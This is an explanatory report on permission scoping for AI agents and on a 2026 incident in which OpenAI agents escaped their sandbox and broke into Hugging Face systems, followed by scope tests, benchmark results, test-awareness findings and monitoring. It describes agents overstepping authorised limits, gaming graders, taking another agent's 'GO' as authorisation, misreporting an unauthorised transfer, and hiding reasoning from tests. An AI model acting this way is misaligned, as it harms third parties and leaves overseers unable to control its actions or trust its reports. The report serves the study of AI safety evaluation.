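### Deciding what a task needs

Predicting permissions from a task's wording results in both missing and unnecessary permissions. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to choose from 15 permissions and tested it on 100 tasks from an invented company. The model withheld a needed permission in 21% of cases and granted an unneeded one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a needed permission in 11% of cases but granted an unneeded one in 42%.

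Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions for a task. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. An agent that needs to read project details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can do so with either of two permissions. One lets the agent change BigQuery data and covers 286 operations across 10 services. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. Which one is smaller depends on whether the user worries more about damage or disclosure.

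Xu found this kind of conflict in 30% to 33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives access to Microsoft's office services, and in 3.2% of comparable Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' tables, so these figures do not measure how often agents in real use face such conflicts.

An agent's needs also change as it works. The GitHub assistant that needed two read-only tools might next have to change code to fix a failing build. Asking the user to approve each new permission is a weak safeguard. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Progent asks less often, and only 6% of its policy updates in AgentDojo needed approval.

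Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and a budget for borrowing others. The price would rise as the agent approached a forbidden combination, such as reading untrusted text, reading sensitive data and being able to send data out. If an agent has already held a share φ of the combination, the price is multiplied by

1 / (1 − φ)

An agent with one of the three pays 1.5 times the base price, and an agent with two pays 3 times. The system refuses the third. Returning a permission does not reduce φ during the session, because the agent may remember what it read. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested whether this works.

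### Permitted tools and mistaken policies

Even an agent that has only the permissions it needs can misuse them. The office agent could paste a private message into the email to Ana, because a rule that fixes the recipient and the attachment does not control what the agent writes. An agent shopping for a user could be tricked into favouring one seller's product among several valid options. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot prevent this. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the package service was also used for unintended purposes.

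Checking calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up over many calls. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that sending one email may be harmless while flooding an inbox is not, but Conseca judges each email separately.

A model can also write the wrong policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian print a sample policy for a request to answer urgent work emails. It uses a case-sensitive pattern that requires "urgent" in the subject line, so it would block replies headed "Server down" or "URGENT". In a second test of Progent, the model judged tools' relevance from their descriptions. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions misleadingly resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed closely related to the task.

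*Aletheia* (2026) tests whether a coding agent needs a permission by removing it and checking whether the agent can still complete the task. This can mislead when either of two permissions is enough, because each looks unnecessary while the agent still has the other. The result also depends on how completely the tests cover what the user wanted.

### Inspecting the limit instead of the model

The main argument for external limits, despite these problems, is that people can inspect them without understanding the model. Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however sophisticated its reasoning. An auditor can check whether the office agent could have emailed an outsider by reading the rules in force at the time, without interpreting thousands of internal features. Progent also guarantees that permissions can only shrink between approvals, whichever model runs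 the agent.

This makes verification much easier if every action passes through the check. Progent, for example, cannot control a product's built-in tools when a user adds it to the finished product as a separate proxy. Specification still depends on someone's judgment of what the task needs. But people can at least dispute a written rule before the agent acts, especially if the rule includes a reason.

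External limits are less useful for checking how an agent uses the information it is allowed to read. For example, an employer could let a hiring agent open only resumes and check the access log to confirm that it opened nothing else, but the log would not show whether the agent had rated an applicant lower because of their name.

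## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and tests of authorised scope

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got past the limits on their network access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a permitted goal, solving computer security exercises, and they pursued it by forbidden means. An agent's authorised scope is the systems and data it may use, and the actions it may take, for a task. Permission systems try to enforce that scope from outside the agent. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether its models stay within their scope when they have a chance to leave it.

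### How the agents left their environment

According to Willison (2026), the exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that academic researchers based on real flaws in popular software. An agent solves a task by exploiting the flaw and retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it ran the tasks without the safeguards it applies to its public products.

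Each agent worked on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, but could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used this service first as a message board for sharing discoveries and then to reach the internet. Some of them guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to their exercises. From 11 to 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some of the company's private data. Most of this activity came from agents running an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, also took part.

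The agents do not seem to have aimed to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. An internal team had already seen an agent using the message board in late May, and in early July security staff found that agents had taken control of the package service. The staff rebuilt the service, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible did not know about the message board, and the company restarted the evaluations.

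The agents gained nothing from the attack. Some had read the benchmark's public grading code, which checks that an agent found the flag and that it did so by exploiting the intended flaw. Most already had the flag by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected to fail the second check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include that check. In the public version, the check restricts agents to task-relevant means, and the agents treated it as another obstacle to a high score.

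### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this probing. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. A path-specific objective would withhold the reward for using such a channel only if a developer had identified it beforehand.

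The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Some imbalance is expected, because an agent that has solved its task has no reason to ask for help. But OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they put in more effort.

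Ignorance of the boundary cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some noted in their written reasoning that they might be out of scope and went on anyway. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution." Another pointed out that its instructions were to attack the exercise's target, not Hugging Face, and paused. It took a different agent's message as authorisation to continue after that agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to join in, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

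The account of what happened in training relies on OpenAI's own analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research says the investigation's scope did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's report.

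### A test with a second flag

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model OpenAI released that September, describes a test of whether a model would do something similar again. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in a nearby service that was not the agent's target. Getting the planted flag takes about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym tasks. Nothing blocks the model from trying, but it should leave the service alone however often it fails at its real task.

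OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The system card gives a higher figure for Sol, 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, and a later run with an updated version of the test gave 59.6%. The announcement says its scores are the maximum at any effort level, so its 48.2% is hard to reconcile with the system card's 55.4%. The difference does not affect the result for Astra, which made no attempt on the planted service in any version of the test.

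Astra solved the assigned task in 1.3% of runs. In nearly all the others, it failed without taking the shortcut, as OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services in unusually hard security exercises, so it provides limited evidence about other tasks. The models were also tested without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not measure their behaviour in normal use. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the test, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks.

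A result of 0% is also weaker evidence when it comes from fewer runs. A model that exceeded its scope 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without a violation (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a developer ran 1,000 such agents, about ten would exceed their scope. More than a thousand agents found each other on the message board before the attack, according to the news site Transformer, and any of them could share a discovery with the rest.

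The system card includes other tests of whether models respect restrictions. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted service | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tries to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
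| Causes harm in simulated office work, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Misbehaves seriously in simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row comes from 54,218 real coding tasks that OpenAI replayed with each model in a simulated workspace. In one of Astra's 34 serious cases, a user asked for an automated helper to fix failing tests. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission on its connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions.

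### Whether OpenAI fixed the cause or the symptom

In a comment that Transformer quotes, Greenblatt called the drop to zero "indicative of whack-a-mole / papering over specific problems" and argued that the underlying drives remained. On this view, Astra may have learned to avoid attacking nearby services during impossible security exercises, but not to respect its authorised scope in general.

The table gives this view some support. Astra's misbehaviour disappeared in the two tests that most resemble the incident but fell by only about half in the simulated coding work. OpenAI had also said in August that it was expanding training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. Such training is a sensible response to the incident, but it would improve results on this kind of test more than on others.

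On the other hand, OpenAI created the tests of warnings and automated refusals only after it had finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them. Astra still did much better than Sol on both. Many of the warnings also concern minor obstacles, where it may be less obvious that trying another way is wrong. The results suggest that some but not all of the improvement carries over to new situations.

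Offering the model a different forbidden route is a better way to tell the two explanations apart. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in a simulated security exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. Other language models simulated all the tools, so Astra could not affect any real system.

AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra took malicious actions outside its scope more often than earlier OpenAI models did. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some of these, it invented identities to deceive developers and tried to get harmful code accepted into their open-source projects. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it took malicious actions outside its scope in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

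This is strong evidence for Greenblatt's objection. Both OpenAI's test and the first version of AISI's left the model to infer that a target was off limits. Astra always made this inference in the test that resembled the Hugging Face incident, but not in the one that offered a different route.

AISI's two versions also test the effect of the instructions. The explicit ban cut the rate by a factor of about 30, so clearer specification can help a great deal. But it depends on somebody thinking of the route to forbid, which is the usual weakness of a banned list. Astra also did not reliably wait for permission. OpenAI reports that Astra asked the user to approve an action in 81% of cases, but that in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

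AISI also had difficulty specifying scope in July. Willison reports that across 122 runs of two of its security exercises, AISI found 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people and organisations. These attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. Two of the 19 cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the most serious involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

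The instructions had listed the simulated networks the agents were supposed to attack and named several systems as out of scope. But OpenAI explains that AISI had also given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. As with the package service at OpenAI, the agents were allowed to use the internet for one purpose but not for another. A list of permitted systems cannot capture that distinction unless it also includes what each system is for.

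Two models can also both score 0% on the planted-flag test but behave differently in other tests. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra that OpenAI added to the system card on 22 September, left the planted service alone too. But in the message-board test, it took unauthorised actions in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while Astra took none. In the simulated coding work, it had about 36% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer for Astra.

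### Varying permission and usefulness

OpenAI's test measures how often a model takes a forbidden shortcut, but not what makes it do so. *Instrumental Choices*, a benchmark from May 2026, varies the circumstances one at a time. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the service down and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval from the finance department.

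The researchers ran ten models three times on eight versions of each task, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The other six models averaged 2.9%, and none exceeded 6.5%.

Each version of the tasks accounts for 210 runs.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut | Share |
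|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, with critical stakes and a threat to existence | 3 | 1.4% |
| Useful, with a vague policy | 14 | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but not useful | 1 | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, with the official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Agents used a permitted shortcut in 8.1% of runs when it was useful but only 0.5% when it was not, so they were not simply trying every available tool. Forbidding the useful shortcut reduced its use from 8.1% to 1.9%. Telling the agents that a great deal depended on the task made no difference. (The overall rate of 5.1% includes the 18 runs in which the agent had permission. Without the two permitted versions, the rate is 68 in 1,260, or 5.4%.)

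Blocking the official procedure, which left the shortcut as the only way to finish, had by far the largest effect. The agents with unsolved ExploitGym tasks were in a similar situation. A test in which the permitted method works could therefore miss most of the problem.

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are weaker evidence than they look, because each model had only 21 runs with the official procedure blocked. A model that took the shortcut in 10% of such runs would have about an 11% chance of never taking it in 21 (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11).

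The agents usually had the information they needed to recognise the boundary. The researchers reviewed all 86 cases and judged that 83 were clear attempts to use the shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document that stated the limits. Some agents misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as a "finance-approved credit transfer".

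In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Adding a policy reminder reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving the agents an approved way to report that they were stuck. The second result supports OpenAI's plan to reward agents for stopping safely, but 18 runs are too few to show how well it would work elsewhere.

### When a model knows it is being tested

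All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as it does in real use. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its test runs and stays within scope in those because it expects someone to be checking. In the rest, it exceeds its scope at a rate *q*, as it would in real use. The test then measures

(1 − *r*) × *q*

If the model recognises 90% of the tests and has a real rate of 20%, the measured rate is 2%. If it recognises every test, the measured rate is zero whatever the real rate is. Running the same test more often would not reveal the difference.

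Astra often mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found such remarks in 50.6% of its runs at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned. In OpenAI's test with the planted flag, when Astra reasoned about the test, it mostly considered whether the task was intentionally impossible. This could influence whether the model gave up, even though it falls short of recognising the planted service as a trap.

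Developers can make tests more realistic, as OpenAI did by replaying real coding tasks. Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of those runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. Stated awareness of being tested therefore does not explain the improvement in that setting.

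The models may also notice a test without mentioning it. *Instrumental Choices* found clear remarks about testing in only 11 of 1,680 runs, but could not count cases in which a model kept its suspicion out of its written reasoning. This is a particular concern with Astra, which has more control over its written reasoning. When OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about how they reasoned, such as alternating capital and small letters without mentioning the rule, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's ability to tell a test from real use separately from its propensity to do so. The distinction is useful because a model that rarely remarks on tests may still be good at spotting them.

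Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its environment might not be real, and it may have attacked other people's projects partly because it thought nobody could get hurt. AISI does not yet know how much this affected the 12% figure. But a belief that the targets are simulated would be a poor safeguard, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly said that parts of their environment were simulated before they took real actions outside their scope.

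Developers can rely less on tests if they also monitor agents in real use, where a violation matters regardless of what the agent believes about its situation. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Monitoring cannot prevent every violation, but an attack on an unauthorised system leaves evidence in the agent's actions as well as its reasoning. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to exploit the planted service and hide what they were doing, a monitor with access to both their reasoning and their actions caught every successful attack.
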